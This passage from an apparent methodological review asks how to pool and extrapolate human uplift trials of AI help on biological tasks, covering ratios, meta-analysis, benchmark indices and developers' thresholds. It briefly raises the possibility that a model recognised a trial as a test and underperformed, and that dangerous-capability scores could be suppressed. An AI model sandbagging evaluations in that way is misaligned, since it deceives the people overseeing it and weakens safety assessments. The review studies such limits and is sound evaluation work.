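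Changing the comparison also changes the estimand, even when the task and the people stay the same. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio, "synergy", which divides the score of people with a model by the score of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, four times as much as novices without them, but the average model working alone scored 41.1%. The uplift ratio is therefore 4.0, while the synergy ratio is 1.0.

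Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that tasks are not interchangeable and propose a way to measure how similar two tasks are. Experts would rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it. A formula would combine the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

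This is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether results carry over instead of assuming they do, but it is so far only a proposal. In a worked example, two biological tasks have a similarity of 0.78, and the formula gives an 88% chance that one is a valid stand-in for the other. The formula's constants are assumed for illustration. With the same constants, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid stand-ins, so constants fitted to real data would have to be very different.

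The example also sets a low standard for validity. It requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, so one would account for about 6% of the variation in the other. Elsewhere, the same paper suggests that a safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.5. Even that would leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Each pair of tasks would also need its own uplift trials, so estimating the relationship would take far more studies than researchers have published.

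## What have attempts to combine the studies produced?

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal meta-analysis of biological uplift studies. Researchers have instead written literature reviews and compiled comparison tables, such as the list of ratios by Vaccaro and colleagues. An early review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), described the research as nascent, often speculative and limited in its methods. Later attempts, which had more trials to draw on, include a review that sorts results by statistical significance, a table that arranges them by model generation, and a statistical model that pools the tasks within one trial.

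### Counting significant results

A narrative review posted online in mid-2026 covers 20 papers, and its author counts 11 uplift trials among them. A table groups the trials by the participants' experience and by whether they worked in a laboratory. Arrows mark results that were better with a model, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones. Only two of the 11 entries have an asterisk: the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, and a 2026 Anthropic trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one.

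The 11 entries come from nine studies, because RAND's and OpenAI's trials each appear under two levels of experience. The review also leaves out some null results. Two Anthropic trials missing from its table appear in a comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In one, 30 experts used Claude 3 and showed no significant uplift. The other, a laboratory trial with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

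The review concludes from the trials by Hong and colleagues and at Los Alamos that in the laboratory "any existing novice uplift is not large enough to be dangerous". But the Los Alamos trial, with five people in each group, could easily have missed a large effect. Even if o1 really had tripled the success rate, from 20% to 60%, a trial of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves say they had too few participants to test for significance. The review also acknowledges this problem, but its conclusion doesn't allow for it.

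A reader who counts significant results can become more confident of the wrong answer as studies accumulate. If models doubled the odds in all of 11 trials, and each trial had the same 36% chance of detecting this as Hong and colleagues had, most of the trials would be significant only about one time in six. With 101 such trials, this would happen about one time in 500.

Pooling trials can reveal an effect that each trial is too small to detect by itself. Suppose that in each of four trials, 12 of 40 people succeed with a model and 7 of 40 succeed without one. No single trial is significant (p = 0.18), so a table that marks significant results with asterisks would mark none of them. Across all four trials, 48 of 160 people succeed with a model and 28 of 160 succeed without one, a ratio of 1.7. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

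Whether a result gets an asterisk for significance also depends on choices unrelated to the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for improvement, which reaches significance more easily, and didn't adjust for testing several tasks. OpenAI adjusted for multiple comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach. On the cell culture task, the Active Site result has a p-value of 0.059 for all 153 participants and 0.025 for the 128 with good attendance. The review reports the improvement as significant without mentioning that this holds only for the smaller group.

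The review also wrongly states that no group in this trial completed all the core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The error matters for combining results because, if nobody had finished, the uplift ratio would be undefined and the main outcome could not contribute to an average.

The review is more useful for showing what has and hasn't been studied. For example, its author found no laboratory trial that measured uplift for experts, although experts may be the first people models could bring to a dangerous level of skill. This gap doesn't depend on how one counts the existing results.

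### Results lined up by model generation

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to convert developers' differently worded capability thresholds into common ones. For biology, it lists a VCT score, an uplift result and the developer's safety judgement for each of seven models. It describes uplift across the full chain of steps to an attack as low and "notably non-monotonic", meaning it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next.

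Here are the table's scores and uplift entries beside what the developers and RAND published:

| Model | VCT score in the table | Uplift entry | Comparison with the original sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 30% | No significant uplift, citing RAND | RAND published its study before GPT-4o came out |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 35% | 1.82 | Correct for the protocol task; the acquisition task gave 2.53 |
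| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 38% | 1.97 | Correct as first published, but Anthropic later lowered the underlying score; its card gives 47.7% for the VCT |
| GPT-5 | About 41% | Expert red teaming | No uplift ratio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 42% | A "less clear" judgement about the higher threshold | No uplift ratio; Anthropic's card gives 48.3% for the VCT |
| GPT-5.5 | About 52% | "Modest" | No uplift ratio |
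| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | No ratio for the protocol task |

The first row wrongly lists GPT-4o as the model RAND's participants used. RAND published its results in January 2024, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* instead lists RAND's unnamed models as "anonymized LLMs". The table also dates GPT-4o to August 2024, which on a chart would put RAND's null result nine months before Opus 4 and its ratio of 1.82. The real gap is at least 16 months, since RAND's models came out before its report. The mistake would make uplift seem to rise much faster than it did, and it also assigns a VCT score of 30% to two unidentified models.

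The table's entry for Opus 4 combines two trials. The ratio of 1.82 comes from the protocol task, which Anthropic designed to test for a higher threshold and reported only in November 2025. The table lists it beside Anthropic's May 2025 decision on the lower threshold, but the trial behind that decision was the acquisition task, which had a ratio of 2.53. A reader could easily conclude that the 1.82 ratio had worried Anthropic.

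"Full chain" also overstates the scope of the protocol task. Participants wrote instructions for one stage of laboratory work, but did not carry them out, acquire anything or plan what would come next. A ratio on this task, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about uplift for the whole process.

The table's VCT scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are about 10 and 6 points lower than those in Anthropic's system cards, possibly because the test versions or the ways of running the test differed. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 also differs. It is about 4 points in the table and 0.6 points in the system cards, so an analyst who compared uplift with VCT scores would get different answers from the two sources.

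Only two of the table's seven rows contain an uplift ratio, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. The evidence for a reversal is Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, along with the raw scores from the protocol task. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They note that the ratios come from small samples without confidence intervals, that the rise and the dip may both be noise, and that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed. They do not interpret the series as approaching a ratio of 2, and they conclude that there is too little evidence to set a common biological threshold. Correcting the errors in the table, if anything, strengthens that conclusion.

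### Pooling tasks within one trial

Hong and colleagues faced a smaller version of the same problem. Their trial had five tasks, and few people completed the hardest ones, so no single task gave a precise answer. After seeing the results, they fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect on each task and the average effect across tasks at the same time. ("Model" in this sense means a set of equations, not an AI system.) In outline, it looks like this:

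log-odds that person *i* passes task *j* = difficulty of task *j* + (effect of AI access on task *j*, if person *i* has it) + skill of person *i*

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It can take any value, so adding an effect to it never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%. The model includes a separate difficulty for each task, so it compares people with and without AI on the same task instead of mixing easy tasks with hard ones.

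The skill term is included because the same 153 people attempted the tasks, and someone who is careful with their hands will tend to do well on several. Without this term, the model would treat five passes by one talented person as five independent pieces of evidence.

The sharing of information happens in the effects. The model assumes that the five effects come from a common distribution, with an average and a spread, and it estimates both from the data. If the spread were zero, AI access would have the same effect on every task, and the model would simply combine all the results. If the spread were enormous, the result on one task would reveal nothing about the others, and the model would leave each estimate alone. In between, it moves each task's estimate towards the average. This is called partial pooling, and a simplified formula shows how far an estimate moves:

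pooled estimate = *w* × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate and τ is the spread of the true effects, both in log-odds. An estimate with a small s stays close to its original value, while one with a large s moves most of the way to the average.

If τ is 0.3, the five tasks have an average odds ratio of about 1.4. On cell culture, the observed odds ratio was 1.79 with a standard error of 0.34, so *w* is 0.44 and the pooled estimate is about 1.55. On the second core task, people with AI did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.82 and a standard error of 0.43. Here *w* is 0.33, and pooling raises the estimate to about 1.17, a small apparent benefit.

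The same thing happened to the trial's main outcome. Slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, a ratio of 0.79, but the Bayesian model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) The two ratios differ because only nine people completed the sequence, so the model relies heavily on results from the individual tasks. Whether 1.32 is a better estimate than 0.79 depends on whether AI access has similar effects on different kinds of laboratory work.

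Hong and colleagues got the figure of 1.42 by using the statistical model to predict results for a task and people that were not in the trial. The model draws a new effect from the common distribution, simulates the results with and without AI, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting interval, 0.74 to 2.62, accounts for both chance and differences between tasks, and 85.5% of the simulated ratios are above 1. Hong and colleagues say this probably rules out uplift of more than about 2.6 on a typical task of this kind.

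To check how much the tasks had in common, the researchers tested how well different versions of the model predicted results they had left out. On their scale, where higher is better, the version with both individual skill and sharing between tasks scored −309.0. Removing the sharing lowered the score only to −310.8, while removing individual skill instead lowered it to −362.7. The data therefore strongly support that people differed in skill, but can barely distinguish between sharing information across tasks and not sharing it.

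If every task had the same true odds ratio, chance alone would make the five observed ratios differ at least as much as they did about two times in three. This is consistent with no true variation between tasks (a τ of zero), but also with a moderate amount, because five tasks provide little information about how effects vary. The width of the interval around 1.42 therefore depends partly on the researchers' prior, their starting assumption about plausible values of τ.

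The average also depends on how hard the tasks are. Doubling the odds of success gives an uplift ratio of about 1.1 on a task that 78% of people pass unaided, but about 1.9 on one that 7% pass. A trial with only hard tasks could produce a higher typical ratio even if AI had the same effect on the odds.

A more awkward problem is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt the third core task. If AI helped people with cell culture, more of them could have attempted the third task, and the analysis would count that one benefit twice. The skill term does not fully correct for this, because it describes the person and not the order of the tasks.

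Even so, this is the most careful pooling published in the field, and it was possible because almost everything except the task stayed constant. The participants, control conditions and laboratory were the same throughout, and the AI systems changed only when two new ones were added in the last two weeks. Because the estimate comes from one trial, 1.42 isn't an average for the literature, and its interval doesn't describe how much uplift a different study would find. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16 also pools results from a single study, across eight sets of questions. The ratios for those sets ranged from 0.92 to 5.4, a much wider spread than on the five laboratory tasks.

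### What a formal meta-analysis would need

A random-effects meta-analysis applies the same idea to whole studies. It needs an effect and a standard error from each study, with all the effects on the same measure. Many of the biological studies do not supply both. Meta published no figures for Llama 3, Anthropic gave its protocol ratios without intervals, and the "±" in Anthropic's earlier results could mean two different things. A trial that compares several models with one control group, such as RAND's trial or Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, can't count as several independent results, because chance variation in the control group affects every model's result.

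Three studies of novices have usable figures. Their tasks are too different for the average to mean much, but the figures can show how the calculation works. The standard errors are for the natural logarithm of the uplift ratio.

| Study | Uplift ratio | Standard error | Weight if all true effects are equal | Weight in a random-effects analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | 1.42 | 0.32 | 27% | 40% |
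| Zhang and colleagues, all question sets | 3.5 | 0.20 | 70% | 49% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 3.0 | 0.97 | 3% | 12% |

If we assume the three studies estimate one true effect, the average ratio is 2.7, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.8. A random-effects analysis estimates a τ of about 0.48, which means true ratios typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.6. In this analysis, the average falls to 2.4 and the interval widens, running from 1.2 to 4.9. The tiny Los Alamos trial also gets more weight, because when true effects differ between studies, a large study provides less information about the effects in the others.

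Someone who wants to predict the next study needs a prediction interval, which covers the likely true effect in a new study instead of the average across all studies. The usual formula, on the logarithmic scale, is:

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies shrinks. With three studies, *t* is 12.7 and the prediction interval runs from about 0.001 to 5,400. This is too wide to be a useful prediction, because three studies are too few to estimate how much results differ between studies. If ten studies, each with a standard error of about 0.3, gave the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 8, which is still wide but within reason.

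### Borrowing the spread from other fields

When there are too few studies to estimate τ, analysts can borrow a prior for it from fields with more data. One independent analyst did this for METR's 2025 trial of software developers, who took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The analyst treated the measured effect as the sum of an average effect across all possible trials, a deviation particular to this trial, and sampling error. Analysts can't estimate the size of that deviation from a single trial, but leaving it out means assuming that a trial with other developers and projects would have had the same true effect.

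To find more realistic values, the analyst used 276 collections of medical trials and six of economic ones, each with more than five measurements. The typical spread between studies on a logarithmic scale was 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics, or factors of about 1.25 and 1.36. The analyst then refitted the METR result with priors that were based on these collections and allowed for a range of spreads instead of a single value.

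From the trial's data alone, the slowdown was between about 2% and 39%. With one of the priors from economics, the average effect across possible trials could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, so the trial was no longer clear evidence of an average slowdown. The probability that AI slows developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior.

As a rough version of this for biology, suppose another team gives novices the same generation of AI systems but designs its own study. To predict the new study's result from Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 3.5, we have to count τ² twice, because either study may be unusual. The table keeps τ fixed, so it understates the uncertainty.

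| Source of the spread | τ | Likely uplift ratio in the new study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 0.22 | 1.7 to 7.2 |
| Economic trials | 0.31 | 1.4 to 9.0 |
| The two large biological studies of 2026 | 0.59 | 0.7 to 19 |

The Active Site estimate of 1.42 is below the first interval and barely inside the second. This is only a weak test, because 1.42 is uncertain, but it suggests that the borrowed spreads are too small. That would not be surprising, because medical reviewers usually combine trials of similar treatments for the same condition, whereas the biological uplift studies range from multiple-choice questions to eight weeks of laboratory work. The METR trial's analyst similarly worried that the effect of AI may vary greatly between tasks where it assists people and tasks where it can replace them.

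A borrowed estimate of the spread between studies (τ) also has to use the same effect measure. For common outcomes, odds ratios vary more than uplift ratios, so a τ from one would be wrong for the other. Borrowing is still better than assuming no variation between studies, provided the analyst tries several priors and shows how much the answer changes.

### Adding the date

A meta-regression extends a meta-analysis to ask whether the effect changes with some property of the studies. For a trend by date, the equation would be:

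log of the uplift ratio = starting level + slope × model date + difference between studies + sampling error

The slope is what people hope to read off a chart. A slope of 0.69 per year would mean that uplift doubles annually, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per explanatory variable. An analyst adjusting for task type, participants' expertise and the state of the safeguards, in addition to time, would therefore need about 40 studies.

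Even ten studies would give only a rough estimate of annual growth. Suppose their models' release dates were evenly spaced over two years, each study had a standard error of 0.3, and τ was 0.59, as in the last row of the table. The 95% interval for the annual growth factor would run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. If the best estimate was that uplift doubled every year, the interval would run from about no growth to about a fourfold rise each year.

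Among the existing studies, only those using written tasks cover the whole period from GPT-4 to the models of 2026, so almost all the information about the trend's slope would have to come from them. RAND, OpenAI and Meta ran the early trials, while Anthropic ran most of the later ones, with its own tasks and with safeguards removed. A regression could therefore hardly distinguish a change in the models from a change in who tested them.

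## Can benchmark scores link studies that share no task?

People who compare AI models face a milder version of this problem. Developers run different benchmarks, and researchers drop a benchmark once models get nearly everything right, so two models released three years apart may have no benchmark in common. A capability index addresses this by estimating one score per model from its results on many overlapping benchmarks. If the same method worked for uplift studies, or if a model's index score could predict how much the model helps people, it would matter less that human trials are scarce.

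### How an index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assign each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with ability around that point. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

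Suppose three models have each been tested on one or both of two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

On the easy benchmark, model A scores 50%, which gives it an ability of 0, and model B scores 88%, which is σ(2) and gives it an ability of 2. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 more than B's ability, or 3. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(1), so its ability is 1 more than the difficulty, or 4. A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, but we can infer that C's ability is 4 units higher than A's and that C would probably score 98% on the easy benchmark.

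Without B's result on the hard benchmark, we would know only that C is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and that difficulty could be any number. The equation would fit the scores equally well whether C was far better or far worse than A.

Even with B, we had to assume the slope of the hard benchmark. C's ability would be 3 if the slope were 2, and 6 if it were 0.5. A second shared model would let us estimate the slope, and more would let us test whether the curve fits.

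Ho and colleagues had many models that were tested on several benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer. Their equation required estimating 253 values, so they had about five scores for each value. Biology benchmarks also have many models in common. For example, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluates 27 models on the same eight tests.

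### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index on a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of Ho and colleagues' scale that the research organisation Epoch AI updates regularly. SecureBio runs its tests with identical settings for every model, whereas many of the scores used in the Rosetta Stone paper came from outside sources with varying set-ups.

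The index combines results on several benchmarks relevant to biological risk, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents its trend line as a key signal that models are becoming more useful for such work. SecureBio's announcement describes capabilities as still rising but gives no index values. Its reports on individual benchmarks include figures, and those for the VCT are the most useful because both people and models have taken the test. The last column below converts each score to a scale like the index's, with the VCT's difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1.

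| Who took the VCT | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 5.1% | −2.9 |
| Expert virologists with internet only | 22.1% | −1.3 |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | −1.0 |
| OpenAI's o3, early 2025 | 43.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% | 0.2 |

The expert and o3 scores come from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and the novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues' study, which used 60 of the VCT's 322 questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol also scored 60% on a molecular biology test and 68% on World Class Biology, a test of very rare specialist knowledge. It outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

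These scores are less exact than they look. SecureBio measured 53.2% on World Class Biology for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, but its later report puts Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 scores therefore differ by about six points, roughly three times the gain on the VCT from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

Refusals can distort the scores much more. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and more than half of the molecular biology test. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 70% of the rest right scores only 35% if refusals count as failures. In an index based on such scores, refusals would look like a lack of knowledge. SecureBio also reports scores for the answered questions alone, which removes that penalty, but the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses.

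The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight. SecureBio modelled its molecular biology and human pathogen tests on the VCT, so an index that counted all three equally would give heavy weight to one style of question.

Whatever its composition, the Bio Capabilities Index measures models working alone, not people using them.

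### Why uplift studies are hard to link

In an uplift study, the test-taker is a person, with or without a model. We can treat the two groups as two test-takers and apply the same equation. Since the difficulty is the same for both, it cancels out, and what remains is:

log of the odds ratio = α × (ability with a model − ability without one)

An easy task and a hard task could therefore give the same odds ratio, but the slope doesn't cancel. The odds ratio was 1.79 for cell culture in the Active Site trial and 4.16 overall in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. If models increased people's ability by the same amount in both studies, a slope 2.4 times as steep for the written questions would fully explain the difference. The equation fits equally well if the slopes are the same and the models helped more with the written questions.

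Using the same models in both studies isn't enough to link them, because different people did different tasks. A link requires either people from the same group doing both tasks or a task that appears in both studies. Zhang and colleagues' study is unusual in having such a link to other tests. Its novices answered VCT questions, so their scores can appear in the same table as those of experts and models. The Active Site trial's five tasks were all physical, and it has no such link.

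An organiser could create such a link cheaply by asking participants in the next laboratory trial to also answer some VCT questions with their assigned tools. The link would still depend on the assumption that a single ability accounts for both results. Even models working alone don't fit that assumption perfectly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. People in a laboratory also need steady hands and patience, which a model may not improve.

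### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues want to avoid linking the tasks and instead learn the relationship between benchmarks and uplift directly. They propose a regression of this form:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point rise in that score. For biology, the proposal is to combine tests of instruction-following with graduate-level biology exams. Analysts would estimate the coefficients from past trials, and developers would run a new trial if the prediction for a new model exceeded a set limit.

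As written, the equation predicts an uplift ratio of 0 for a model that scores zero on every benchmark. A model that provides no help should have a ratio of about 1, so the equation also needs a constant, which is one more coefficient to estimate.

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of harmful-task studies contains nine uplift ratios from five sources. RAND's anonymous models have no benchmark scores, which leaves eight ratios. These cover only five models, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears three times and Opus 4 twice. A regression on four benchmarks, such as SecureBio's knowledge tests, has five coefficients including the constant. Five coefficients can generally reproduce each of the five models' average ratios exactly, even if the ratios were random numbers.

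The effective number of models is even smaller. GPT-4 is the only identified model tested on OpenAI's questions, so once the analyst allows for differences between tasks, its result can't help estimate how uplift changes with capability. The four remaining models are all from Anthropic. The two 2026 studies don't help much either, because their data points have about the same benchmark score and so can't be used to tell whether uplift rises or falls with capability.

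Anthropic's protocol trials suggest how unstable the predictions would be. Opus 4 scores about 35% on the VCT and Opus 4.5 about 38% in the table by Anterola and colleagues. Their ratios, as first published, are 1.82 and 1.97. A straight line through these points predicts a ratio of about 2.8 for a model that scores 54%. The prediction falls to about 1.7 if Opus 4.5's ratio is instead 1.80, which is based on its revised score and an unchanged control score.

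Using an index instead of separate benchmarks would reduce the coefficients to a constant and one slope, and would avoid having to separate the effects of benchmarks that rise together. In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's single ability score predicts its results well on most benchmarks that have many scores. This supports using an index, but it also means that several benchmarks contain much the same information, so a regression can't identify which of them matters for uplift. However, the index weights benchmarks by how well they fit together, and the tests that best predict help in a laboratory might fit worst.

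Benchmarks also contain no information about the control group, whose tools improve too. It would make more sense to predict how well people do with a model and measure the control group separately each time.

### Tracing participants' failures to benchmark tasks

SecureBio proposes that researchers go through trial participants' conversations with models, identify where the advice helped or failed, and match each instance to a benchmark task that tests the same skill. Where no such task exists, researchers could write one. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another didn't, the first should also score higher on the matching task. Benchmark results that passed this check would be the "correlates of uplift".

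Matching benchmark questions to individual steps uses more of each trial's data than a regression on its headline ratio. For example, if each of the 22 steps in the Active Site analysis had its own matching questions, an analyst could test whether people with model access gained most on the steps where models score highest on those questions.

But using a separate coefficient for each step would require estimating 22 coefficients from one trial. A single slope shared by all the steps would be easier to estimate, although the 22 results overlap heavily. That slope would also describe differences between steps, whereas a developer wants to know what happens if the model improves and the steps stay the same.

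Comparing models is harder because Active Site participants could switch between them freely. Participants who were struggling may have been more likely to switch, which would make the models they switched to look worse than they were. A fair comparison would require researchers to assign models at random, and none of the laboratory trials described so far did this with two generations of model on the same task.

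A commenter on SecureBio's post considered how the method might work with the Active Site records. Researchers would judge whether wrong advice caused a failure, then whether a newer model would have given better advice, and then whether better advice would have changed the outcome. The commenter warned that this requires many assumptions and is unlikely to give a clear answer.

A rough calculation shows that the projected uplift depends heavily on how often corrected advice leads to success. In the Active Site trial, 73 of the 77 people with models did not complete the core tasks. Suppose that bad advice contributed to 60% of these failures and that a newer model would correct 70% of the bad advice. If half of the people who got corrected advice then finished, completions in the group would rise from 4 to about 19, and the uplift ratio would rise from 0.79 to about 3.8. If only a tenth of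 them finished, there would be about 7 completions and the ratio would be about 1.4. Benchmarks can help to estimate the 70%, but measuring how often good advice leads to success requires a trial.

The commenter still saw value in individual cases where a newer model would clearly have avoided a mistake made in the trial. These cases could show which obstacles have disappeared since then, but they would not give a new uplift ratio.

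### Does uplift follow benchmark scores?

The best-known evidence against a close link comes from comparing the VCT with the Active Site trial. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the VCT. Participants in the trial could use o3, but models had no significant effect on how many people completed the core tasks. Ho and Berg describe the VCT as explicitly testing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up through experience, so one might have expected it to predict laboratory success better than a textbook exam would.

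The contrast shows that a model beating experts on such a test doesn't guarantee a large benefit for novices. The two could still be related, since the trial could have missed a useful effect. The VCT also covers tissue culture techniques, and cell culture was the task with the best evidence that models helped. This is consistent with a link between test scores and benefit to novices, but cell culture was also one of the tasks that many people passed, which made an effect easier to detect.

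A trial with one generation of models can't show how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise. A small effect at a VCT score of 44% is consistent with either a small effect at 60% or a sudden jump. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, whose use took off once they became good enough for many real programming tasks. A line fitted to results from before such a jump would not predict it.

Model scores should be strongly linked to human scores on written questions, where participants can copy a model's answer. Even there, the ratio of human score to model score varied between tests in Zhang and colleagues' results. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, about half of the 49.2% that models scored alone. On LAB-Bench, they scored 42.2%, about 70% of the models' 60.5%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they matched the average model.

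The conversion may also change as people learn when to trust models. In the same study, 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If people become more willing to accept correct answers, their scores could rise without any improvement in the models, though they could also become more willing to accept wrong answers.

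In the closest thing to a direct test, protocol scores fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 did better on most automated tests. A regression trained on benchmark scores would have predicted a rise. This is only weak evidence against a link, because the time limits differed.

### What a few good trials could do

SecureBio responds to doubts about benchmarks by arguing that a few well-designed trials could calibrate a much larger and cheaper programme of automated tests. This plan is reasonable, and the current lack of calibration data is a reason to collect some.

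Ho and colleagues provide a precedent for converting an index into another measure. They compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons, which express a model's capability as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Using about 60% of the models to fit a line and the rest to test it, they found that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The fitted relationship is:

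time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They had both measures for roughly two dozen models, and they did not compare individual benchmarks that shared fewer than five models with METR's data. One benchmark with about ten shared models explained 97% of the variation, but they suspected that the figure was so high partly because there were so few models. This conversion was also easier than one from an index to laboratory uplift, because both measures test models without people.

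For uplift, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to an older model, a newer model or no model, with the same task and time limit for everyone. At least three models with well-separated benchmark scores would be better, because two aren't enough to test whether the relationship between scores and uplift is a straight line. Researchers would also have to run the benchmarks on the exact versions that participants used, with the same safeguards. The score of a version of Opus 4 that refuses most questions is a poor measure of what participants could learn from a version that answers them.

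The trials would have to be large. Suppose the control group passes a task 55% of the time, people with the older model 69% and people with the newer one 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models, researchers would need about 240 people in each group, or 720 in all. METR gives the cost of the Active Site trial as $1.9 million. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 720 people would cost about $9 million. This is expensive for one trial but could be good value if the result applied to many later models.

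Unlike a single benchmark, an index lets researchers replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one and keep the same scale, provided that enough models take both tests. The calibration would still become outdated if people got better at using models or the control group got better tools, so researchers would have to repeat it from time to time.

The link could also fail if developers stood to gain from a particular score. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers inflate their results and found abilities only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicise than on others, which was not statistically significant. But for dangerous capabilities, a developer may benefit from a low score. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on these tests while the model's underlying ability continued to grow.

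Researchers could check a calibration by publishing a prediction for a new model before running a trial on it. They would give expected success rates for people with and without the model, with intervals, and then see whether the results fell inside them. Repeatedly passing this test would justify using the method in place of some human trials, but a good fit to the trials used to build it would not be enough.

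## Can so few points be extrapolated to a danger threshold?

An analyst can predict when a trend will cross a threshold only if both use the same units. Uplift trials produce ratios, scores and pass rates, but the biological thresholds that developers have adopted are written descriptions without any number that a trial could measure.

### How developers word their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two, High and Critical, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one. The table paraphrases the thresholds, using the OpenAI and Google DeepMind definitions that Anterola and colleagues quote.

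| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
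| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Gives uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replaces the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Not stated |

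The three lower thresholds are similar, but none of them specifies how much help is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial of ordinary size could detect only an effect near the upper end of that range. If 0.01% of novices could succeed with a model, the model group would need about 30,000 people, compared with 77 in the Active Site trial, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

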